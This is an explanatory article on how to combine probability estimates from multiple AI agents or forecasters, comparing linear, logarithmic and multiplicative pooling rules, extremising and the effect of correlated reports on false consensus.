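# How AI agents should pool uncertain beliefs without false consensus

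## What does it mean to pool beliefs, and when is a consensus false?

Pooling beliefs means combining several agents' probabilities for the same claim into one probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this problem forecast aggregation and gives an example. A meteorologist has to give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, but three weather models that she trusts equally put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. A pooling rule is a formula for combining these into one number. Several such rules exist, and they do not all give the same answer.

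Groups of AI agents raise the same problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a language model inside a software loop in which it plans, acts through tools, observes the result and starts again. Developers give several of these agents a question that none can answer with certainty, and often treat their agreement as confirmation. Sometimes it is, because ten agents may agree when ten separate lines of evidence point the same way. But they may also agree because all ten read the same web page, and their final answers alone don't show which happened. In the theory of pooling, anything that gives an answer or a probability counts as an agent, including a person, a weather model or a single run of a language model.

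### Beliefs as probabilities

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy behind most of this theory, starts from the idea that beliefs vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that she is alive, is less confident that her next conference presentation will go well, and strongly disbelieves that it will be about the Mongol Empire. A probability between 0 and 1 expresses the strength of each belief.

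Calculations are often easier with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability, in this case 4/5, or 0.8. Odds of 1, also written 1:1, are called even odds and correspond to a probability of one half.

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to change its belief when evidence arrives. Call the odds before the evidence the prior odds and the odds afterwards the posterior odds. Then

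posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a claim is true, so its prior odds are 1:1. It then receives a report that the claim is true, from a source that is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is true, the source reports "true" with probability 0.7. If the claim is false, it reports "true" by mistake with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7:3, and the posterior odds are 7:3, which is a probability of 0.7.

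The answer matches the source's accuracy only because the agent started from even odds. An agent that started at 0.1, or odds of 1:9, would move to 7:27, a probability of about 0.21. Neyman gives a more extreme medical example: if 0.1% of people have a disease, and a test is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it than for those who don't, a positive result raises the probability of disease only to about 1%.

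A good record isn't enough to make an agent's yes evidence for a claim. The agent must also be more likely to say yes when the claim is true than when it is false. An agent that answers yes to every question is right 70% of the time if 70% of the claims put to it are true, but its yes is equally probable whether a given claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the answer leaves the odds unchanged.

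### Calibration and scores

A single outcome doesn't show whether a probability was a good one. An agent that gave 0.7 to a claim that turned out false may have judged its evidence perfectly. But an agent's probabilities can be checked over many claims. The agent is calibrated if a share p of the claims to which it gives probability p are true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent gives 0.7 to two hundred claims and 140 of them are true, it is calibrated at 0.7. If only 110 are true, it is overconfident and should have given them 0.55.

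Calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can be calibrated by giving every claim the same probability, equal to the share of claims that are true overall. If half the claims in a set are true, an agent that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true. A useful agent also has to distinguish claims that are likely to be true from those that are not. Scores that compare each probability with the outcome reward both abilities.

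Two such scores are standard. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that gave 0.8 to a true claim scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Had the claim been false, the score would have been 0.8², or 0.64. Lower is better, and one averages over many claims. (Neyman flips the sign and adds up the squares for both outcomes, so that the forecast of 0.8 on a true claim scores −0.08. Forecasters come out in the same order.)

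The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, if the claim is true, and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it is false, since the agent left only 0.2 for that outcome.

Both scores are proper, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. They differ near certainty. If an agent goes from 0.99 to 0.999 on a claim that turns out to be false, its Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.980 to 0.998, while its logarithmic score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. If the agent had claimed complete certainty, its logarithmic score would have been minus infinity. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. That difference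 matters for groups that talk themselves into near-certainty.

### Agreement, confidence and correctness

Suppose five agents give a claim probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65. If asked for a yes or a no, all five answer yes, so the vote is unanimous even though no agent is confident. Agreement on an answer is therefore different from shared confidence, where every agent gives the answer a high probability. Neither makes the answer correct, because correctness depends on the world.

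System designers have a reason to conflate agreement with correctness, since agreement is usually easier to observe. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes using agreement as a stand-in for confidence. Three or four models from different families vote, and the system takes the majority answer and uses the size of the majority to judge whether to trust it. If the vote is split, the system uses more computation on the question. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. The paper acknowledges that when the models share a misconception, unanimous agreement is "confidently wrong" and no method based on agreement can help.

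False consensus is agreement, or shared confidence, greater than the group's combined evidence warrants. To see what "warrants" means here, imagine a single reasoner who has everything that the agents know between them, counts each original source once, and applies Bayes' rule. The probability this reasoner reaches is the one the evidence supports. (The reasoner needs a prior, and if the agents cannot agree on one there will be a range of defensible answers instead of a single number.)

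A group can become more confident than its evidence justifies even when its members already agree. Suppose three agents start from even odds and read the same report, which has a 70% chance of being right. Each agent should end up at 0.7, and so should the group, so their agreement on 0.7 is justified. The consensus is false if the group counts the report three times and announces 0.93.

A group can also agree more strongly than its evidence supports. Suppose five agents each hold an independent report that is right 70% of the time, and three reports favour yes while two favour no. A yes and a no of equal quality cancel, so the combined evidence is equivalent to a single yes report, which gives odds of 7:3. If the two dissenters go along with the majority before anyone counts the votes, the group votes five to nothing. Somebody who took those votes for five independent yes reports would arrive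 at odds of about 69:1.

A false consensus can still be right, and in both examples it usually is, because the claim is true seven times out of ten. The word "false" describes the strength of the agreement, not the claim. A consensus at a well-founded 0.7 is therefore not false, even though it will be wrong about three claims in ten.

The excess confidence still worsens the group's score. Over many claims with this much evidence behind them, a group that says 0.7 gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one that says 0.93 gets 0.26. That is worse than the 0.25 an agent with no evidence would get by always answering 0.5, even though the group started with real evidence and favors the correct answer more often than not.

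Other writers use the term differently. For Reid and colleagues, false consensus occurs when agents working on a task come to agree on an incorrect conclusion and reinforce it. This definition suits an investigation after something has gone wrong, when the right answer is known, but it is harder to use beforehand. It also excludes a group that copies one guess and happens to be right, even though that group would copy the next guess in the same way. A designer can instead look for excess confidence while the question is still open, by tracing what each agent relied on. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) uses the term for cases where people in social media echo chambers overestimate how much others agree on an issue. The five-agent example doesn't involve that mistake, because every agent does end up saying yes.

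### Where AI systems pool beliefs

The simplest way to pool beliefs uses only one model. In self-consistency, a developer runs the same model on the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and takes the most frequent final answer. The runs do not interact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the runs are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as runs are added. Voting can also work for a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are spread over many different values while its right answers match.

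The proviso matters because voting finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and every other answer less often, more runs make that wrong answer more likely to win. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that agreement does not always indicate correctness. It also describes variants that weight each sampled answer by the model's own confidence instead of counting all answers equally.

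Developers routinely have language models grade the output of other language models. A single judge may be too strict or too lenient in its own way, so the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test for language models, uses a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and decides each assertion by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the reasoning behind such panels to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority vote gets more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. Using models from different families is meant to make their errors nearly independent.

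In multi-agent debate, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds, and then a vote or a further model settles the result. This is meant to let a good argument from one agent correct the others. Some versions also use the agents' confidence. Lin and colleagues describe ReConcile, which gives more weight to the votes of more confident agents after adjusting for the different scales on which models state their confidence. They also describe DebUnc, which attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message so that the receiver can give less weight to uncertain ones.

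Commercial products now often put one agent in charge. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a beta feature for its GPT-5.6 models, a root agent divides a task among subagents and merges their results into one answer. In OpenAI's sample request, three agents review a change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and the root agent reconciles conflicting findings. All the subagents run on the same model and can use the same tools. xAI's *Multi Agent*, also in beta, launches either 4 or 16 agents to discuss a query, and a leader agent then synthesizes the discussion.

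Neither product prescribes a pooling formula. The lead agent decides how to weigh the reports and writes up the result. By default, xAI's product shows the user only the leader's answer and tool calls, and keeps the other agents' reasoning and outputs encrypted. So unless the leader mentions it, the user can't tell whether sixteen agents agreed or split nine to seven.

It is less clear how common all this is in ordinary organisations. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, financial services, online marketplaces and AI, and found in mid-2026 that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start several worker agents in parallel. Panels of judges and votes over repeated samples don't need a system of connected agents, and a developer can add either to a single model in an afternoon.

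A group in any of these arrangements can reach a false consensus in three ways. The agents may share evidence or errors, so their agreement looks like independent confirmation when it is not, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns. They may answer in sequence and copy earlier choices, each for a sensible reason, until no agent's own evidence affects the outcome. Or an agent that had the right answer may give it up simply because the others assert a different one.

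## Which formula should combine several probabilities?

Suppose three agents give a claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the claim had a probability of 0.5 before any of them looked at evidence. Three well-known pooling rules combine the agents' probabilities into 0.70, 0.73 and 0.95.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, trace it to one of the earliest papers on the subject, which Mervyn Stone published in 1961. The formula is

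p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the three agents' pool is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.70.

Logarithmic pooling, also known as geometric pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds instead. That amounts to multiplying the odds together after raising each to the power of its weight:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The three agents' odds are 9, 1.5 and 1.5. Their product is 20.25, and with equal weights the pooled odds are its cube root, about 2.73, which is a probability of about 0.73. (If a question has more than two possible answers, one does the same with the probabilities of each answer and then rescales the results to add up to 1.)

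Multiplicative pooling also multiplies odds, but it gives every agent full weight and counts the prior odds, o₀, only once:

o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀).

With an even prior, o₀ is 1, so the pooled odds are the full 20.25 and the probability is about 0.95.

### Why the pool can exceed every report

The first two rules are averages, so their results always lie between the lowest and the highest report. The third result is higher than any report, which is correct if the agents started at even odds and each saw separate evidence. By Bayes' rule, the agent at 0.9, whose odds rose from 1:1 to 9:1, must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9:1. The two agents at 0.6 each saw weaker evidence for the same conclusion, with a ratio of 3:2. No agent has seen all three pieces of evidence, but a reasoner who had would multiply the ratios and arrive at odds of 20.25:1.

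This reasoning requires the agents to be calibrated, to share a prior, and to have evidence that is independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Independence here means that among true claims, and likewise among false ones, knowing what one agent saw doesn't help predict what another saw. If all three agents had read the same document, 0.95 would be false consensus.

The multiplicative pool depends heavily on the prior. If the prior had been 0.6, the two agents who say 0.6 would have learned nothing, and the multiplicative pool would be 0.9. Neyman's three weather models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70% for a hurricane in Miami. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%. The multiplicative pool is about 8% if the prior was even, but about 88% if the prior was 10%, because then the first model's probability reflects no evidence either way and the other two reflect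 evidence for a hit. Multiplying odds without knowing the agents' prior can therefore make a likely event look unlikely, or the reverse.

### Four axioms

Statisticians have tried to choose a pooling rule by listing properties, called axioms, that a good rule should have and working out which rules have them. Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed this work in 1986, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List did so again in 2016. F denotes a pooling rule, and P₁, …, Pₙ denote the agents' probabilities.

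The first is unanimity preservation, which says that if all the agents hold the same probabilities, the pool should match them: F(P, …, P) = P. Linear and logarithmic pooling satisfy this, but multiplicative pooling does not. For example, with an even prior, three agents at 0.6 each have odds of 1.5, which multiply to 3.375 and give a pooled probability of about 0.77.

Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event A to depend only on the probabilities that the agents give to A itself:

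F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = h(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)),

where the function h may differ from one event to another. Koliander and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the marginalisation property, which holds if one gets the same result whether one merges some of the possible answers before pooling or afterwards. Linear pooling has this property. In fact, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, note that with more than two possible outcomes, it is the only rule that satisfies both this axiom and unanimity preservation.

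It is less clear that eventwise independence is desirable. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, imagine two experts and three outcomes. The first expert has nearly ruled out outcome 1 and gives probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The second has nearly ruled out outcome 2 and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. If both are calibrated, outcome 3 is almost the only one left, and logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%. Linear pooling leaves it at 49.98% because both experts gave it that probability. The evidence for outcome 3 is in the probabilities they gave the other two outcomes, which a formula with eventwise independence cannot use when pooling the probability of outcome 3.

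External Bayesianity concerns new evidence that everyone sees. Let a superscript E mark probabilities after an update on evidence E. The axiom is

F(P₁ᴱ, …, Pₙᴱ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴱ,

so it should not matter whether the agents update first and someone pools the results, or someone pools first and updates the pool. Suppose our three agents all see a report that is nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Dividing their odds by nine takes them from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5, 0.14 and 0.14, and the average of these is 0.26. But if one averages first, to get 0.70, and then divides those odds by nine, the answer is 0.21. So linear pooling fails the axiom. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.23 in either order, because the weights add up to 1 and the factor of one ninth passes through unchanged. Genest proved in 1984 that logarithmic pooling satisfies the axiom.

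Multiplicative pooling fails much more badly when the prior is held at one half. Pooling before updating on the shared report gives 0.69, while updating first gives 0.03, because the formula then counts the report three times. Updating the prior in the formula as well restores 0.69, but this requires knowing that the report was shared.

The last axiom is individualwise Bayesianity, which applies when only one agent sees the new evidence:

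F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴱ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴱ.

Evidence that only one agent has should move the pooled odds as far as it would move a single reasoner's odds. Multiplicative pooling meets this condition, unlike the two averaging rules. With three equally weighted agents, logarithmic pooling takes the cube root of the new likelihood ratio, so 8:1 evidence moves the pooled odds by a factor of only 2.

No rule can satisfy both unanimity preservation and individualwise Bayesianity. If two agents start at 0.5 and each privately sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, both will report 0.8. Unanimity preservation then requires a pool of 0.8, while applying individualwise Bayesianity twice requires odds of 16:1, or a probability of 0.94. The right answer is 0.8 if the agents saw the same piece of evidence and 0.94 if they saw different pieces, but they report 0.8 in both cases.

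So the axioms describe the rules but don't determine which one to use. Even a bad rule, one that copies the first agent and ignores the rest, satisfies the first three. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) make the general point in *Every pooling rule has its world* that axioms leave open both which rule fits the way a particular set of reports arose and how much worse another rule would do.

### Choosing a rule by the score

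An agent that knows nothing about the evidence can choose a formula based on how the pooled probability will be scored. Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper matches a pooling rule to each proper score, and the two standard scores match the two averaging rules.

Each scoring rule is linked to a pooling formula by the amount an agent has at stake, meaning the difference between its score if the claim is true and its score if the claim is false. Under the Brier score (with the sign flipped so that higher is better), an agent that reports p has a stake of p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. Under the logarithmic score, the stake is ln p − ln(1 − p), the logarithm of the odds. The matching pool is the probability whose stake equals the weighted average of the agents' stakes. This gives linear pooling for the Brier score and logarithmic pooling for the logarithmic score.

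Neyman and Roughgarden compare the matching pool with reporting the probability of one agent, picked at random according to the weights. They prove that no other report guarantees as large an improvement over this baseline as the matching pool. In our example, the agents' average Brier score is 0.11 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false. The linear pool of 0.70 scores 0.09 and 0.49, which is 0.02 better in each case. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool has the same kind of advantage, 0.063 in each case.

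The guarantee of beating a random pick holds in every situation, but it is weak, and it gets no stronger when the agents' evidence is independent. If the three agents did have independent evidence, the claim would be true 95% of the time, and a pool of 0.70 would have an expected Brier score of 0.109, compared with 0.045 for a pool of 0.95.

The choice of score also affects how much an extreme report counts. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. The 2022 paper argues for the lower figure when the experts are calibrated, because 0.1% then reflects very strong evidence and 50% reflects none. If the first expert is merely overconfident, the logarithmic pool will be too low. This vulnerability also matters when learning the weights from experience. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if nothing ties the forecasts to the outcomes,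 no method can guarantee losses close to those of the best fixed weights in hindsight. If every expert is calibrated, their algorithm's expected shortfall against those weights over T rounds grows no faster than √T log T, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, reaches the same pairing in a different way. In his example, two agents have incoherent probabilities: one gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.1, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.6. One can repair each pair by moving to the nearest pair that adds up to 1, where "nearest" can mean the smallest squared distance (the measure behind the Brier score) or the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (the one behind the logarithmic score). Repairing before pooling gives the same result as repairing afterward if one uses squared distance with linear pooling, or Kullback–Leibler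 divergence with logarithmic pooling. The order matters if one mixes them. For example, dividing each agent's numbers by their sum (the Kullback–Leibler repair) and then averaging with equal weights gives the claim 0.54, while averaging first gives 0.50. Pettigrew says that these results support no conclusion by themselves, but extend whatever case one already has for a pooling rule or a measure of distance.

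### Treating opinions as data

Peter Morris in the 1970s and Robert Winkler in 1981 treated an agent's opinion as an observation, like a thermometer reading. The person pooling the opinions then updates on them with Bayes' rule. The evidence is the whole set of reports, so the likelihood ratio is the probability of those reports if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false.

How far a report of 0.9 should move someone's belief then depends on the agent's track record. Suppose an agent has reported 0.9 for about 30% of true claims and about 10% of false ones. Its 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who starts from even odds should move to a probability of 0.75. If the agent had reported 0.9 more often for false claims than for true ones, its 0.9 would be a reason to doubt the claim.

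Multiplicative pooling is the special case in which reports are independent given the truth. After a calibrated agent reports p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so the report's likelihood ratio is those odds divided by the prior odds. Independence allows the ratios to be multiplied, which gives the formula above. When reports are dependent, their joint probability doesn't factor. An agent that always copies its neighbour's 0.8 leaves the ratio at 4:1 instead of raising it to 16:1, and partial dependence gives a ratio somewhere between.

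This answers the whole question in principle, but someone has to supply the joint probabilities. Three agents that report in steps of 0.1 can produce 1,331 different combinations of reports, and each combination needs one probability if the claim is true and another if it is false. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the approach as natural but computationally intractable in full generality. Koliander and colleagues explain that most of the early work on numerical quantities assumed that the agents' errors follow a joint normal distribution. Three agents then require only three variances and three correlations, but someone still has to estimate them.

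### Pushing the average away from one half

Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a much cheaper correction in 2014. Take the average of the log odds and multiply it by a single number γ:

pooled log odds = γ × (average log odds).

Setting γ to 1 gives the logarithmic pool with equal weights. A larger γ pushes the answer further from one half, which forecasters call extremising. For the reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the pooled probability is 0.73 when γ is 1, 0.82 when it is 1.5 and 0.95 when it is 3. The result at 3 is the same as multiplicative pooling from an even prior.

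*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reasons for extremising that Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave in 2014. The first is that the probability scale has ends. An agent that is nearly certain can only err in one direction, so errors tend to pull the average report towards the middle of the scale. The second is that each agent holds evidence the others lack. Each agent is right to be cautious about what it hasn't seen, but averaging keeps all of that caution even though the group has seen more. The same reasoning explains Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting's 2010 theorem that a linear pool can need recalibration even if every forecast in it is calibrated.

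In both 2014 studies, extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But the usual formula implicitly treats 50% as the neutral point and moves the pooled probability away from it, when it should move it away from the prior. Suppose a claim has a base rate of 10% and two agents with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found evidence for the claim, so their combined probability should be about 62%. Extremising with γ = 2 instead lowers it from 30% to 16%.

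### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They simulated several "worlds", each a complete probability model for two reports and a yes-or-no outcome, and derived the correct combined probability in each. They then measured how far other rules fell short over 100,000 rounds of betting. In each round, a gambler divides all her money between yes and no in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. A gain of one bit doubles her money, and her average gain per round is the logarithmic score plus a constant. The table gives her loss in bits per round compared with a gambler who knows the correct probability.

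| World | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative | Gain with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each report assumes a different reading of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Independent evidence, but each agent doubles its log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

In the first world, the question is ambiguous. Asked about "Cambridge", one agent gives 0.3, assuming the question means the English city, and the other gives 0.8, assuming it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is the plain average, 0.55. Because the reports are about different cities, multiplying their odds as if they were evidence about the same case loses more than the entire available gain, and the gambler would do better to say 0.5 every time.

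In the second world, one model sees an image and the other sees the accompanying text, and averaging loses 21% of the gain. This loss compounds, so after 100 rounds the gambler who averages has about 1/478 as much money as the one who multiplies. With a prior of 0.3 instead of an even one, multiplying without correcting for the prior loses 0.056 bits per round. Logarithmic pooling has the smallest worst-case loss across the three worlds, which is some argument for using it when one can't tell which world one is in.

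Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports and an even prior, all three rules land on the same side of one half, because each exceeds one half exactly when the reports add up to more than 1. A developer who checks only whether answers are right would therefore miss the differences between the rules, which matter when a decision uses another threshold. In one test, a system decides whether to send an answer for human review, and the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from releasing a faulty answer. Averaging independent reports then produces a loss of 0.182 per round above that of perfect foresight, while the lowest achievable figure is 0.165. With three reports, the rules can also give different yes-or-no answers. For example, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.25 average to 0.48, but their logarithmic pool is 0.52.

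In the simulations, a single extremising factor γ was exactly right for two calibrated agents when their evidence was independent (γ = 2) or identical (γ = 1). When each agent had one shared observation and one of its own, the best γ was 1.2, and it still lost 0.044 bits per round because the right adjustment depends on what the shared observation was each time. Correcting this loss requires a record of which evidence the agents had in common.

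Sometimes none of these rules applies, because the numbers are not probabilities of the same claim. For example, a system might write two candidate programs with success chances of 0.3 and 0.8. The chance that at least one works is 0.86 if they fail independently, but only 0.8 if the better program works whenever the weaker one does.

In all these worlds, the researchers knew how the reports arose. They didn't study how to infer this from data, and they used no language models.

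### Pooling forecasts from language models

Peng and colleagues instead had real forecasts and no model of how those forecasts arose, so they learned the weights. Their data come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events and scores forecasts once the answers are known. They took 70 language-model forecasters, with forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026, and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18. The members of each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. The researchers used half the questions to fit the weights and half to test them. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score on the test half, then formed every possible pair from the weaker models, 1,121 pairs in all, and tested whether any pair could match the best model.

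With learned linear weights, 11 of the 16 groups had at least one pair that matched or beat the best model, and every group had a pair that scored within 5% of it. But the researchers identified these pairs by their results on the test questions, which a developer can't do in advance. Of all the pairs, 28.1% matched or beat the best model with learned linear weights, compared with 7.5% with learned logarithmic weights, 6.2% with the plain average and 4.6% with the equal-weight logarithmic pool. Learned linear pooling did at least as well as both members of the pair 95.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the plain average. Larger pools added little. Twelve groups had a trio that matched or beat the best model, and eleven had a set of four or of five that did.

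The learned linear weights did not have to add up to 1, so this result does not show that linear pooling as defined above is better. In one group of nine older models, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23. If both models forecast 0.9, the pool would be 0.61. This pair scored 0.152, well ahead of the best single model's 0.180, but the formula lowers every forecast as well as combining them. The learned logarithmic rule can move forecasts toward or away from 0.5, but it can't lower them all, because two forecasts of 0.5 always stay at 0.5. So part of the gap between the two rules may come from models whose forecasts were too high, a bias that only the linear rule could correct.

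The fitted weights are consistent with this explanation. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues found the largest gains, the best linear pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, compared with roughly 1 in the five groups that include GPT-5.1 or a later GPT model. As a control, the researchers also recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched the group's strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. This suggests that combining forecasts adds something beyond recalibration, though there were also more pairs than single models, so at least one pair was more likely to do well by chance. The largest group has 136 pairs and only 17 single models.

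In a stricter comparison, with nine groups that shared at least 4,000 questions, the best logarithmic pair's weights always added up to between 0.65 and 0.85. That sum acts as γ, and because it was below 1, the fitted rule pulled the pool towards one half, whereas extremising had helped in the forecasting tournaments. Shared evidence alone would only bring γ down to 1, so a lower value suggests that the models' forecasts were too extreme to begin with, or too often wrong on the same side. Applying an extremising factor from the tournament studies would have made these pools worse.

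The right rule therefore depends on how the agents arrived at their probabilities. The table below shows this for three agents that report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for a claim with a prior of 0.5.

| How the reports came about | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each report assumes a different case, and only one case applies | Linear, weighted by the probability of each case | 0.70 if the cases are equally likely |
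| The agents started from different priors and saw the same evidence | Logarithmic, weighted by trust in each agent | 0.73 with equal trust |
| Calibrated agents with a common prior saw independent evidence | Multiplicative, counting the prior once | 0.95 |
| As in the row above, but some of the evidence overlaps | Logarithmic with γ between 1 and the number of agents, as an approximation; an exact answer requires knowing what they shared | Between 0.73 and 0.95 |
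| The evidence is independent, but every agent doubles its log odds | Halve each agent's log odds, then add them | 0.82 |
| The agents have a long record on similar questions | A Bayesian model of their reports, or weights learned from the record | Depends on the record |
| Each report is the chance that a separate attempt succeeds, and the question is whether any will | One minus the product of the failure chances if the attempts are independent; the highest report if the best attempt covers the others | 0.98 or 0.90 |

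## How much evidence does one more agreeing report add?

Suppose two agents report that a claim is true. Each report is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the prior is even. If the second agent copied the first, its report adds nothing and the posterior stays at 0.70. If the two reports are independent given the truth, their likelihood ratios multiply to 49:9 and the posterior is about 0.845.

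A pooling rule that sees only the reports has the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same number. The two correct answers are 0.145 apart, and any single number must miss one of them by at least half of that, or about 0.072. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for reports of any reliability p above one half, where the unavoidable error is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

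The proof assumes that each agent's reliability is already known, so a longer record of each agent's accuracy doesn't help. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help either.

Someone who knows how often agents copy can do better on average. Agreement is a sign of copying, because a copy always agrees, while two independent agents of this quality agree only 58% of the time. If copying and independence are equally likely beforehand, agreement raises the chance of copying to 63%, and the posterior for the claim should be 0.753. That figure would be calibrated over many such pairs of agents, but too high for those that copied and too low for those that didn't.

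### The effective number of reports

Most cases lie between copying and independence. Two agents may read some of the same documents, or misread different documents in the same way, so their errors are correlated but not identical. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out what such reports are worth when each is a numerical estimate with a normally distributed error.

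Let each of k estimates have error variance v, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error variance of their average is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of m independent estimates would have error variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reports:

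m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With normal errors of equal size, the average contains all the information the estimates carry about the truth, so k correlated reports are worth exactly as much as m independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As k grows, m approaches 1/r, so reports with this correlation are never worth more than two independent ones, however many there are.

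| Correlation r | 2 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler call these ceilings "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein were also surprised by how little a correlated expert usually adds (*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, 1991). At a correlation of 0.5, the tenth report adds about 2% as much evidence as an independent report would.

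Human experts are often correlated at least this strongly. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen forecasts were worth about 1.6 independent ones. Errors are usually less correlated than forecasts, though, because people tracking the same truth agree partly for that reason. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the same formula to a panel of nine language-model judges and found that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

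Picking agents for low correlation alone would be a mistake. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts become more correlated when they weigh their information alike, and less correlated when their judgements contain more random noise. Adding noise to every agent's judgements therefore lowers r and raises the effective number, but it also raises v, which makes the average of their answers worse.

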